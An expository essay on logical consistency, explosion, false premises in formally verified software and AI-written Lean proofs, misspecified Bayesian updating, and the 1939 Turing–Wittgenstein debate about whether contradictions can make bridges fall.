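# Consistency, false premises and the correction of beliefs in reasoning systems

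## What consistency guarantees and what it does not

In logic, a set of statements is consistent if it does not imply both a statement and its negation. The notion applies to anything that stores statements and draws conclusions from them, such as a person's beliefs, a scientific theory, a database or a computer program. Philosophers and logicians have long treated consistency as a minimum requirement for such a system. It is a weak requirement, since a system can meet it and still be wrong on every point. A system can also fail to meet it while being right on nearly every point.

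### Basic terms

A premise is a statement from which a piece of reasoning starts, such as "the last bus leaves at eleven". An axiom is a premise that a formal system adopts without proof. A deduction is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. For example, if the last bus leaves at eleven and it is now half past eleven, it follows that the last bus has gone. If the company has since moved the last bus to midnight, a traveller who reasons this way reaches a false conclusion, but the reasoning is still valid because validity concerns only the step from premises to conclusion.

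The traveller lacks true premises, meaning premises that are true of the situation they are applied to. The premises taken from last winter's timetable were true for last winter's journeys but may be false for tonight's.

"The meeting is on Tuesday" and "the meeting is in Leeds" are consistent because both can be true. An inconsistency can be hard to see. Take "the report is due on Wednesday", "the meeting is the day after the report is due" and "the meeting is on Tuesday". Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot, and noticing this requires working out that the first two put the meeting on Thursday. That conclusion belongs to the set's deductive closure, which is everything that follows from the statements in the set. Even one statement has an infinite closure. "The meeting is on Tuesday" entails "the meeting is on Tuesday or it is raining", and any other statement could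 replace "it is raining". No person or machine ever writes out a whole closure, so a system never explicitly contains everything that follows from its contents.

Many beliefs come in degrees, called credences, which run from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks rain fairly likely tomorrow might have a credence of 0.7 in rain. Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability: none is below 0, a certain truth gets 1, and the credence that one or the other of two incompatible things will happen is the sum of the credences in each. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain must therefore have a credence of 0.3 in no rain to be coherent, and 0.6 would be incoherent. Coherence does for credences roughly what consistency does for statements, and it doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Credences of 0.99 in rain and 0.01 in no rain are coherent even if the day turns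 out dry.

### How a contradiction entails everything

Classical logic is the system that Boole, Frege and Russell developed and most university courses teach. In it, every statement follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this rule explosion, and its derivation takes four lines. Let P be "the shop opens on Sundays" and Q be "the Moon is made of cheese".

1. P.
2. Not-P.
3. P or Q. (This follows from line 1, because an "or" statement needs only one true side.)
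4. Therefore Q. (By line 3 at least one of the two holds, and by line 2 it is not P.)

The same argument works for any statement Q, not just one about the Moon. A program that stores both P and not-P and applies the rules of classical logic without limit can therefore derive both "yes" and "no" as answers to every yes-or-no question.

The argument is usually named after the twentieth-century logician C. I. Lewis, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered it in the twelfth century. Objections usually target line 4, which uses disjunctive syllogism, the rule that lets us infer Q from "P or Q" and "not-P". The rule seems safe because not-P normally rules P out. But in this derivation P is also a premise, and it was the only ground for line 3. Someone who accepts both premises can already explain why "P or Q" holds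 by pointing to P, and so has no reason to infer Q. The Cologne School rejected the rule in the late fifteenth century, and many designers of paraconsistent logics, which do without explosion, reject it today.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* goes further and holds that anyone who denies explosion must deny disjunctive syllogism. That seems a little hasty. Milne (2020) notes in *Disjunction and Disjunctive Syllogism* that Lewis's derivation also relies on other rules for "or", so a critic could reject line 3 instead. Peter Abelard, a contemporary of William's, favoured an account of inference that would support rejecting that line. It requires the sense of the premises to contain the sense of the conclusion, and a statement about opening hours contains nothing about the Moon.

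Defenders of the classical rules answer that if a statement and its negation are never true together, then no situation makes lines 1 and 2 true and Q false, so the derivation can never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Disjunctive syllogism is also hard to give up. Someone who knows that the keys are in the coat or the car, and doesn't find them in the coat, uses it to conclude that they are in the car.

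Both sides can agree that nobody uses explosion to find things out. The philosopher Mark Colyvan illustrated this in 2008 with the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem about prime numbers. In naive set theory, the set of all sets that are not members of themselves both is and is not a member of itself. This contradiction, known as Russell's paradox, implies the Riemann hypothesis by explosion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has ever claimed credit for this proof.

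### False premises and contradictions

A false premise does not necessarily entail every statement. Popular accounts of explosion sometimes say that it does, because they take the principle's Latin name, *ex falso quodlibet* ("from the false, anything"), literally. A false premise entails at least one falsehood, itself, but it can also help to entail truths. For example, "all whales are fish" and "all fish breathe air" are both false, but together they entail that whales breathe air, which is true.

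A false premise does not in general entail everything. From "the last bus leaves at eleven", a traveller can derive the false conclusion that no bus leaves at midnight, but nothing about what the Moon is made of. An argument is valid only if there is no possible situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. The last bus could leave at eleven while the Moon is made of rock, so the premise does not entail that the Moon is made of cheese. Only a contradiction, open or hidden, entails everything, because there is no possible situation in which it is true.

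The two cases are easy to confuse because a false premise often appears alongside a truth that contradicts it. Adding "0 = 1" to the ordinary axioms of arithmetic makes every statement derivable, but only because those axioms already entail that 0 and 1 are different. A system with a false premise may run for years without contradiction and become inconsistent when it takes in a correct observation. For example, a traveller who believes that the last bus leaves at eleven and then sees one leave at midnight has gained a true belief, but their beliefs are inconsistent until they revise one.

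### Consistent and false

Consider three statements:

- All whales are fish.
- All fish lay eggs.
- All animals that lay eggs have feathers.

The statements "all whales are fish", "all fish lay eggs" and "all egg-laying animals have feathers" are all false. Whales are mammals, some sharks bear live young, and crocodiles lay eggs but have no feathers. The statements are still consistent, because all three would be true on a planet where whales were fish, all fish laid eggs and had feathers, and no other animals laid eggs. It follows from them that whales have feathers. No further deduction from the three statements will expose this error, but looking at a whale will.

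The method of imagining a planet is general. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which the computer scientist Aaronson explains in *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, shows that if the standard rules of logic yield no contradiction from a set of axioms, then the axioms have a model, meaning a structure of which all of them hold. Consistency therefore guarantees that some world, possibly an imaginary one, fits the statements, but not that the actual world does. *The consistency of inconsistency claims* (Oxford University Press, 2016) explains that a true theory must be consistent, because it proves only truths and contradictions are not true, but that infinitely many consistent theories in the language of basic arithmetic are false.

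Consistency does not guarantee truth even in mathematics, where nobody checks claims by observation. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, supplies a counterexample in arithmetic. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with addition and multiplication. Gödel showed how to code formulas and proofs as numbers, which turns "Peano arithmetic is consistent" into a statement about numbers, roughly "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the Peano axioms". Logicians abbreviate this statement as Con(PA). The theorem states that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA).

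Adding the opposite statement, not-Con(PA), to Peano arithmetic as a new axiom gives a theory that is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. If the enlarged theory were inconsistent, Peano arithmetic alone could refute not-Con(PA) by contradiction. It would then prove Con(PA), which the theorem rules out. So the enlarged theory is consistent, yet it proves the false statement that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

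The logician Solovay (2004) gave this example in *PA is consistent*, a mailing list reply to the exercise "Can a consistent theory prove a false sentence?" The example may not convince readers who doubt that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Solovay offered them a version built on Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker system. This version needs only methods that logicians generally regard as the standard for finite, constructive proof.

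Aaronson calls the enlarged system a "self-hating theory" and asks what would happen if one demanded to see the alleged proof of inconsistency. The theory entails that some number X codes this proof. But Peano arithmetic can check, for each ordinary number, that it codes no such proof, so the theory also entails that X is not 0, not 1, not 2, and so on. X is greater than 10^500,000 and any other number one could write down. No particular calculation contradicts the claim that X exists, so calculation never exposes the mistake. In the theory's models, X is a fictitious extra number that comes after all the ordinary ones. One can see the mistake only by comparing the theory with the numbers it was supposed to describe.

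Oxford University Press's article gives a further result about the enlarged theory, called S here. S is consistent, so the statement "S is consistent" is true. But adding this true statement to S produces a contradiction. S contains the claim that a contradiction is provable in Peano arithmetic, and everything provable in Peano arithmetic is provable in S, so S entails that S is inconsistent. Adding the false statement "S is inconsistent" keeps the theory consistent. Anyone who started from S and accepted new statements only when they agreed with the old ones would therefore reject the true statement and accept the false one. Agreement with existing beliefs is a sound test of a new statement only to the extent that the existing beliefs are true.

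### Why arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency

The example rests on the second incompleteness theorem, whose proof is short in outline. Let T be a formal system whose axioms an algorithm can recognise, and which contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* follows Gödel's own sketch, which comes to this:

1. By means of the coding, one constructs a sentence G such that T proves G to be equivalent to "T does not prove G".
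2. If T proved G, T would be inconsistent. The proof of G would be a finite object, open to mechanical checking, so T would also prove "T proves G". By step 1 that amounts to not-G.
3. Step 2 is elementary reasoning about strings of symbols, and T is strong enough to reproduce it. So T proves "if T is consistent, then T does not prove G".
4. Suppose that T also proved "T is consistent". It would then prove "T does not prove G", and hence G itself. By step 2, T would be inconsistent.

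A consistent T therefore does not prove its own consistency. Most of the work is in step 3. For Peano arithmetic, verifying just one of the conditions it relies on takes about a dozen pages.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns only derivation inside one particular system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out that many theories can be shown conclusively to be consistent by other means. Standard set theory, for example, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But set theory is the stronger of the two, so anyone who worries about its consistency needs a still stronger theory. The theorem also does not cover every system of arithmetic. The logician Dan Willard devised some that are too weak for Gödel's construction and do prove their own consistency.

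A theory's proof of its own consistency would be worth little. By explosion, an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* concludes that such a proof would give no reason to trust the theory that produced it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem did, however, damage the mathematician David Hilbert's hope of proving powerful theories consistent from within a much weaker and less doubtful one. If set theory cannot prove its own consistency, no weaker theory can prove set theory consistent either.

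### Inconsistent and mostly true

Suppose an address book contains a thousand statements, including "Maria's birthday is in May" and "Maria's birthday is not in May." Exactly one of these two is true, because one is the negation of the other. Any inconsistent set of statements contains at least one falsehood, but the other 998 statements in the address book may all be true, giving it 999 truths in total. A consistent set of a thousand statements about feathered whales might contain none, because consistency does not guarantee any truths about the world.

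The comparison changes if one counts what follows from the entries instead of the entries themselves. In classical logic, every statement and its negation follow from the address book, which makes the full set of consequences useless as a source of answers. Much of what follows from the whale set is false, but at least not every statement follows from it. The usefulness of an inconsistent record therefore depends heavily on what people derive from it. The address book can still help someone look up a plumber's telephone number, because that person never uses the entries about Maria.

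In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, an electron orbits the nucleus without radiating energy. But Maxwell's equations, which were also part of the theory, imply that an orbiting electron must radiate because it is accelerating. The theory was therefore inconsistent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paraconsistent logic points out that physicists did not infer every possible claim about electrons from it.

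If a system without contradictions can be wrong throughout, we need to know how such systems err and how far the damage from a false premise extends. If an inconsistent theory or record can still be useful, we need to know what keeps the contradiction from spreading and when that fails. In either case, a person or procedure has to find the false statement and replace it with a better one. Deduction gives only limited help, because a contradiction shows that at least one premise is false but not which one.

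## How a consistent system errs when its premises are false

Valid deduction from a false premise can lead to false conclusions without any contradiction. If an engineer enters the wrong strength for a grade of steel and then correctly calculates the load a bridge can carry, the answer will be wrong even though the calculation is consistent. Alan Turing worried about a different fault, that bridges might fall because of a contradiction in the mathematics. The engineer's error can affect only results that depend on the strength of the steel, so it doesn't affect the width of the river, which was measured separately. Rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal the error, because the arithmetic is correct.

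### How small doubts add up

People seldom reason from a premise they know to be false. More often they are nearly sure of each of many premises and want to know how sure they can be of what follows. Call the probability that a statement is false its uncertainty, so that a statement with a credence of 0.99 has an uncertainty of 0.01. A bound associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams limits the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion C to the sum of the uncertainties of its premises:

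u(C) ≤ u(P₁) + u(P₂) + … + u(Pₙ)

If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false too. So the probability that the conclusion is false cannot exceed the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability cannot exceed the sum of each premise's probability of being false, since the sum counts any case with two false premises twice.

With two premises at 0.99 each, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.98. As Adams and Levine observed in 1975, it takes many such premises to make a conclusion seriously uncertain. With 100 premises at 0.99, the uncertainties add up to 1, so the guaranteed minimum falls to 0. The conclusion's actual probability then depends on how the premises are related. Suppose the conclusion is that all 100 are true. If the premises are independent, its probability is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If they are all readings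 from one instrument that either works or doesn't, they are either all true or all false, and the probability is 0.99. If exactly one premise must be false and nobody can tell which, the probability is 0.

A conclusion is safer when it follows from either of two premises alone, because it can be false only if both premises are false. If the premises are independent and each has a 0.99 probability of being true, the probability that the conclusion is false is at most 0.0001.

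In all these cases the reasoning is deductive, so any doubt about the conclusion comes from the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* contrasts deduction with the inference from a thousand white swans to "all swans are white", where the conclusion may be false even if every premise is true. But people can only include the doubts they have in Adams's sum, so a premise that nobody thought to question counts as 0 and the total comes out too small.

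### Smith's argument about correct programs

Formally verified software is the clearest example of how false premises lead a consistent system into error. Programmers write a specification, an exact description of what a program should do, and then prove that the program meets it. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so mistakes in the reasoning are rare. When verified software fails, the first place to look is therefore the premises.

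On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large force of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The Moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the system's designers had not foreseen. The people who met to assess the threat disbelieved the report because the equipment was new, international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof that the warning system was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

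Smith's argument starts with the model that designers form before building a program, a simplified picture of the situation that keeps some features and omits the rest. A model of traffic, for example, includes how long a car takes to cross a junction but not the driver's temper. Programmers then write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof of correctness establishes that any machine that follows the program will satisfy the specification, but not that the model fits the world. If the designers at Thule left the Moon out of their model, a specification based on it would have left out the Moon too, and the proof would still have succeeded. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call this property "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

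A specification can also fail to match what its author wants. Suppose a programmer wants to factor numbers and specifies that, given C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, then enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the programmer forgot to require that neither factor be 1. Even with that requirement added, a program could meet the specification by answering −1 and −14. Smith doubted that anyone can rule out every such unwanted result. A buyer who specifies a refrigerator's temperature, power use, price and volume has not excluded one that throws things across the kitchen when the door opens.

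Simulations do not check the model against the world either, because programmers build them from the same model. Smith did grant that verification is useful. Attempting a proof forces people to spell out their model, and they often find bugs while doing so.

The argument establishes that there is a gap between proof and world, but not how often systems fail because of it. In a column that egdaylight quotes, the engineer Nancy Leveson writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. This is an expert's judgement, and she gives no count to support it. Two research groups have looked for faults in verified systems and recorded where they found them.

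### Where testers found the faults

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports three years of testing compilers for the language C. The group's tool, Csmith, wrote random programs, each with only one correct meaning. The group translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the majority's was almost certainly at fault. The group reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

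One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of the translation correct. Six of the bugs that made it produce wrong code were in the front end, the first stage of processing the source program, which the proofs did not cover. Two others came from a false premise. The developers' description of the PowerPC processor, which they used in the proof, omitted a 16-bit limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The proof therefore allowed CompCert to produce instructions with numbers too large to fit. The developers had relied on the assembler, the next tool in the chain, to catch such numbers, and it did.

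Yang and colleagues were most impressed that they found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part of a compiler that rearranges code to make it faster, after about six years of processor time. They had found bugs in that part of every other compiler they tested.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months studying IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. In these systems, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to stay in agreement when messages are lost and machines crash. The researchers read the code and specifications, tested the servers with duplicated packets and interrupted disk writes, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

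They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement, although these are notoriously hard to implement.

Most of the faults in the shim layer were false premises. Verdi's developers assumed that a single read from the network returns a whole request. A read can return only part of a request, and when it did, the server crashed. Chapar's developers assumed a reliable network, but their servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol under which packets can get lost or arrive twice. If an old update arrived a second time, it could overwrite a newer one, and a user might then see a reply but not the message it answered.

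IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that discards repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a bug. They said they had known of the omission and did not understand the property they were proving to include exactly-once execution. Fonseca and colleagues replied that most people who build on such a system would expect that guarantee. The two groups of experts wanted different things from the same specification, which is the difficulty Smith described.

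One fault in IronFleet's tools could invalidate the verification. If the prover crashed, the script that read its output reported success, even for a program that asserted something obviously false.

For comparison, the group sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing totals, since the unverified systems are larger and have many more users, and three prototypes are a small sample. They suggest the proved parts were so reliable because a fault survives there only if the developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the checker.

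### Valid proofs with false premises in 2025 and 2026

People now produce many more machine-checked proofs, and AI systems write many of them. One popular tool is Lean, a language for programs and proofs whose small core, the kernel, checks every proof. Ten AI agents recently used Lean to build a file compressor, lean-zip, and to prove that compressing and then decompressing a file of up to a gigabyte gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes setting another AI agent to attack lean-zip in April 2026. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code and two faults elsewhere. One was in the code that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about.

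The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the unverified code that every Lean program relies on to reserve memory. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the amount a program requests. If the request is close to the largest number the machine can represent, the sum wraps round to a small one, like a car's odometer passing 999,999. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and may read far more data than that into the reserved space. Every proof about a running Lean program assumes that the runtime works. The proofs about lean-zip remained valid, but that premise was false for very large requests.

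Errors in specifications turn up in software that millions of people use, such as the cryptographic library HACL*, parts of which run in Firefox and Linux. Bhargavan (2026), who helped develop the library, reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that in nine years of use the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications they had been verifying the code against. Each time they had to change the code and the proofs. More often, the bugs came from about 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code.

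A similar-looking dispute concerns another library, libcrux, which Bhargavan's company Cryspen maintains. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) lists thirteen flaws in libcrux and a companion library, nine in unverified code and four in the specifications and proofs. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, describes one of the four. A wrong rounding constant in the specification turned a compressed 0 into 832, where the published standard requires 0. The code was correct. By the firm's account, the project's build settings made the checker accept the proof linking the code to the specification without examining it, so this was an unchecked proof rather than a valid proof from a false premise.

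In the most expensive recent case, nobody had asked the provers to establish the property that failed. Balancer is an exchange that runs as programs on blockchains and holds its users' deposits. On 3 November 2025, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), attackers took more than $100 million from its second version by exploiting a calculation that rounded in the wrong direction. Certora (2025), a firm that had verified parts of Balancer, traced the fault the same day. Rekt News' *Balancer* adds that the firm had proved key solvency properties of that version in 2022, such as that nobody could create new shares in a pool without a deposit behind them. Those proofs did not cover the direction of rounding, so, as with the factors 1 and 14, people had proved less than they needed.

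In these cases human developers chose the premises. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that learns its premises by playing computer games without being told the rules. The system writes the rules it infers in Lean and proves theorems about them. The researchers altered two game levels so that the player's budget was just below the minimum needed to win, and ran the system three times on each. In all six runs it produced a proof, accepted by Lean's kernel, that no sequence of moves wins within the budget.

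The levels were unwinnable, so all six verdicts were right. But in two of the runs, some of the rules the system had learned were wrong, so the minimum cost it proved for a win was too high. It had validly reached a true verdict from false premises. When the researchers told it only that a cheaper win existed, the system revised its rules and proved the correct minimum in both cases. According to Pan and colleagues, such a proof carries over to the real game if the learned rules reproduce every cheapest way of winning. The kernel cannot establish this from the learned rules alone, because it is a claim about the game.

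Even in pure mathematics, a formal statement can differ from the one people meant. Google DeepMind and others maintain *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of 7,559 statements in Lean. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that misrepresented the intended mathematics (*Formal Conjectures*, 2026). *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports 4,833 warnings from a search of five sets of test problems written for theorem-proving programs, along with their variants. Of these warnings, 398 came with a machine-checked demonstration that something was wrong. One problem had hypotheses that contradicted each other, so anyone could prove its conclusion by explosion.

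Mathematicians have learned to check that a problem is stated correctly before celebrating its proof. In November 2025 the AI system Aristotle proved a Lean version of problem 124 in a catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős. In Lean Zulip's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Kevin Buzzard asked for somebody to confirm the formal statement before everyone got excited. The statement did contain an unintended extra hypothesis, but *Formal Conjectures* records that the proof did not use it. A more important error was in Erdős's own version. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Aristotle's proof was correct, but it settled an easier question than the one Erdős presumably intended.

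Checkers can also fail. Openwall (2026) carried an advisory in August about a flaw in Lean's kernel, which accepted certain expressions that confuse one type of object with another. Better checking would fix a flaw like that, but it would not have helped with Balancer or the game, where the proofs were valid.

### Coherent credences that settle on a falsehood

Reasoners who work with degrees of belief face the same problem. They can keep their credences coherent at every moment and still grow more and more confident of something false. The standard way to learn from evidence is Bayes's rule, which gives the new credence in a hypothesis H after an observation E:

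P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the credence in H before observing E, P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true, and P(E) is the overall probability the reasoner gave E beforehand. If P(H) is 0, the right-hand side is 0 for any observation the reasoner thought possible, so the credence in H stays at 0 however many such observations are made.

Suppose a coin has heads on both sides. A reasoner who starts with a credence of one in a million in this, and otherwise takes the coin to be fair, doubles the odds on two heads with every toss. After 30 heads the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour. A reasoner who starts at 0 is still certain after a million heads that the coin is fair. Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, is to keep credences of 0 and 1 for matters of logic. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible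 that they might be mistaken.

The advice is hard to follow completely. Anyone who writes down a statistical model lists some hypotheses and so gives every other hypothesis a credence of 0. If the process that produces the data is not on the list, the model is misspecified.

Take a reasoner who allows only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads with probability 0.4 or with probability 0.6, and who starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. The coin is in fact fair. Each head is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as probable on the second hypothesis as on the first, so it multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After any number of tosses, the odds are therefore

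1.5^(heads − tails)

Suppose a reasoner assumes that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, and considers the two equally likely, but the coin is fair. In 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, the standard deviation of the difference. If there are 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, the odds in favour of 0.6 are 1.5^100, or about 4 × 10^17 to 1. The reasoner is then all but certain that the coin is biased towards heads, although only 50.5% of the tosses were heads. If there had been 100 more tails than heads, the reasoner would have been just as certain of the opposite bias. In about 86% of such experiments, the odds exceed 1,000 to 1 in favour of one of the two false values.

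The coin is in fact fair, and this sequence of tosses is about 7 × 10^79 times as probable under that hypothesis as under the one the reasoner came to favor. Even a starting credence of one in a billion billion would have been enough for the reasoner to strongly favor the fair coin, but it had given that hypothesis a credence of 0.

Robert Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) that, under certain technical conditions, such a reasoner's credence concentrates on the listed hypotheses closest to the true process. The closest hypotheses are those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average over the true process of ln(p/q), where p is an outcome's probability under the true process and q is its probability under the hypothesis. For the fair coin, the divergence is about 0.020 for both 0.4 and 0.6. Because the two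 tie, the reasoner never settles permanently on either, and a long run of tails can move them from near certainty in one to near certainty in the other. If the list had been 0.4 and 0.7, the reasoner would have settled on 0.4, because the divergence for 0.7 is about 0.087.

Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that a reasoner with a long list of hypotheses cannot count on reaching even the least bad one, which may be good enough for the purpose. Their result appears in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It*. (Statisticians call a method inconsistent when more data do not lead it to the right answer, which has nothing to do with contradictions.) In one simulation, they applied Bayes's rule to 100 data points and a list of polynomial curves of degree up to 50. The true curve, a flat line at zero, was on the list, but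 the model was wrong about the noise. It assumed the same random scatter everywhere, whereas about half of the points had no scatter and lay exactly on the line at a single spot.

The method favoured complicated curves that wiggled to follow the noise in the remaining points, even though one would expect points without error to make the line easier to find. In further simulations with longer lists, it shifted credence to worse and more complicated models as the data increased. This happens because the method combines hypotheses, and a blend of many bad curves can predict the data better than any single curve on the list. Bayes's rule then increases credence in the bad curves for their part in the blend. The same method performed well when the data did fit the assumption about noise. The experiments use artificial data chosen to bring out the problem, so they show that it can happen with an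 ordinary model, but not how often it does.

### Why internal checks miss the error

A system could contain exactly the same statements and credences in two worlds, one where its premises are true and one where they are false. A search for contradictions, a second run of the proof checker or a test of coherence uses only what is in the system, so it must give the same result in both worlds. A system that passes when its premises are true therefore also passes when they are false.

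People can find errors by comparing one part of a system with another, because they drew on something outside the system, such as a published standard or their knowledge of the subject, when they wrote the parts. The wrong constant in libcrux's specification disagreed with the code, and a completed proof attempt would have exposed it. *Formal Conjectures* includes 2,144 simple test statements, added partly to check whether new definitions behave as mathematicians expect. But if the same omission affects both parts, they agree, and comparing them does not reveal it. For example, *AI4SLT* (2026), an account of using AI agents to formalise statistical theory in Lean, reports that three wrongly stated theorems survived several rounds of the AI's own review, until a person constructed counterexamples.

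An observation can differ between the two worlds, so it can expose a false premise that no internal check can detect. The people who doubted the alarm at Thule knew where Khrushchev was, and the game-playing system corrected its rules after learning that a cheaper win existed. But the observation has to conflict with what the premises imply, and somebody has to notice the conflict. The reasoner with the coin never meets an outright contradiction, because a coin with a bias of 0.6 can produce any sequence of heads and tails. The warning sign is that the favoured hypothesis predicts about 6,000 heads and there were 5,050, a shortfall of 19 standard deviations. Applying Bayes's rule to the two listed hypotheses does not reveal this shortfall, so the reasoner has to compare the prediction with the count and be willing to consider a hypothesis that was not on the list.

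## Whether a contradiction can make a bridge fall: Turing against Wittgenstein

In 1939 the mathematician Alan Turing and the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein each taught a course at Cambridge on the foundations of mathematics. Turing also went to Wittgenstein's classes, as Big Think's *Turing and Wittgenstein* recounts, and the two argued there about whether contradictions in mathematics do any harm. Wittgenstein lectured without notes, so *Wittgenstein's Lectures on the Foundations of Mathematics, Cambridge, 1939* is based on notes taken by four listeners.

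The engineer who enters the wrong strength for a grade of steel has a false premise and a consistent calculation. Turing was worried about the reverse case, in which the engineers' data are right but their calculus is inconsistent and nobody has noticed. (A calculus here is any system of rules for calculating or for deriving statements.)

### Turing's argument

The argument grew out of the liar paradox. If a man says "I am lying", it follows that he is not lying, and from that it follows that he is. Wittgenstein thought it strange that this should trouble anyone. Turing replied that people usually take a contradiction as a sign that they have done something wrong, but in this case they cannot find the mistake. Wittgenstein answered that there was no mistake and asked what harm the contradiction would do.

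Turing's answer was that it would come when somebody applied the mathematics. Matthíasson (2020), in *Contradictions and falling bridges*, quotes his example. Clerks receive a system of calculations and use it to build a bridge, the bridge falls down, and only afterwards does somebody find a contradiction in the system. Turing did not set out his premises one by one, but his remarks come to this:

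1. A calculus is fit for building bridges only if correct steps lead from true statements to true statements.
2. If a calculus contains a hidden contradiction, correct steps can lead to a false statement without anyone noticing.
3. So nobody can rely on a calculus until they know that it contains no hidden contradiction.

The claim about hidden contradictions is true, because one half of any contradiction is false. The premises show that an inconsistent calculus is unfit for use. But the conclusion that people must know a calculus to be consistent before they use it needs a further premise, that people may rely only on what they know to be fit. Hardly anyone could meet that standard, given the limits that Gödel found on consistency proofs. Engineers also build with steel whose strength they know only approximately. The premises do support the weaker conclusion that a hidden contradiction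 is a risk like others and worth some effort to find.

Turing seems to have thought the risk very high. *Wittgenstein Vs Turing* (Reda, 2013), a blog post that gives no page references, reports that he said it is "almost certain" that something will go wrong somewhere if the calculus contains a contradiction. Wittgenstein replied that nothing had ever gone wrong in that way.

Vanrie (2024), in *Not a difference of opinion*, argues that Turing wavered between an empirical prediction and a logical observation. On this reading, Wittgenstein was asking what Turing's claim amounted to, and never denied that the disasters would happen. Turing could believe that he had explained why contradictory calculi are mathematically defective only because he kept moving between the prediction and the observation. The distinction is useful. Correct steps in an inconsistent calculus can lead to a falsehood,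 which is a point of logic and needs no evidence from collapsed bridges. Turing's "almost certain" is a forecast about clerks and bridges, for which he offered no evidence. Still, the logical point alone seems reason enough to call a calculus defective if its users want truths from it.

### Wittgenstein's reply

Wittgenstein allowed that a bridge might fall because the engineers had used a wrong natural law, for instance a wrong coefficient, or because somebody had multiplied wrongly. He objected that Turing seemed to believe in a third possibility, that the calculus itself was wrong.

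Wittgenstein resisted this because of his view of mathematics. According to Matthíasson, he took "25 × 25 = 625" to be a rule for describing things, not a description of anything. Someone who has 25 boxes of 25 apples and counts only 624 concludes that they miscounted or that an apple has gone missing, not that the multiplication is false. People can find such a rule useless for some purpose and adopt another, but on this view no count of apples could show it to be false.

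Wittgenstein also held that a contradiction does no harm before anyone finds it. Suppose a country's statutes require the vice-president to sit next to the president on feast days, and also to sit between two ladies. If he is ill on every feast day, nobody notices the conflict. When he does attend, the country has to change a statute, but the earlier dinners were still in order. Marion and Okada, in *Wittgenstein on Contradiction and Consistency*, trace the idea to conversations of 1930, in which Wittgenstein said that one can look for a contradiction only if there is a method of looking for it. Without a method, he thought, it made no sense to ask whether the axioms contained a hidden contradiction. The logician Torkel Franzén thought this view radical, and possibly the only consistent anti-realism about elementary mathematics in the philosophical literature, but he considered the question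 about bridges reasonable (Franzen 2003, *Re: Wittgenstein?*).

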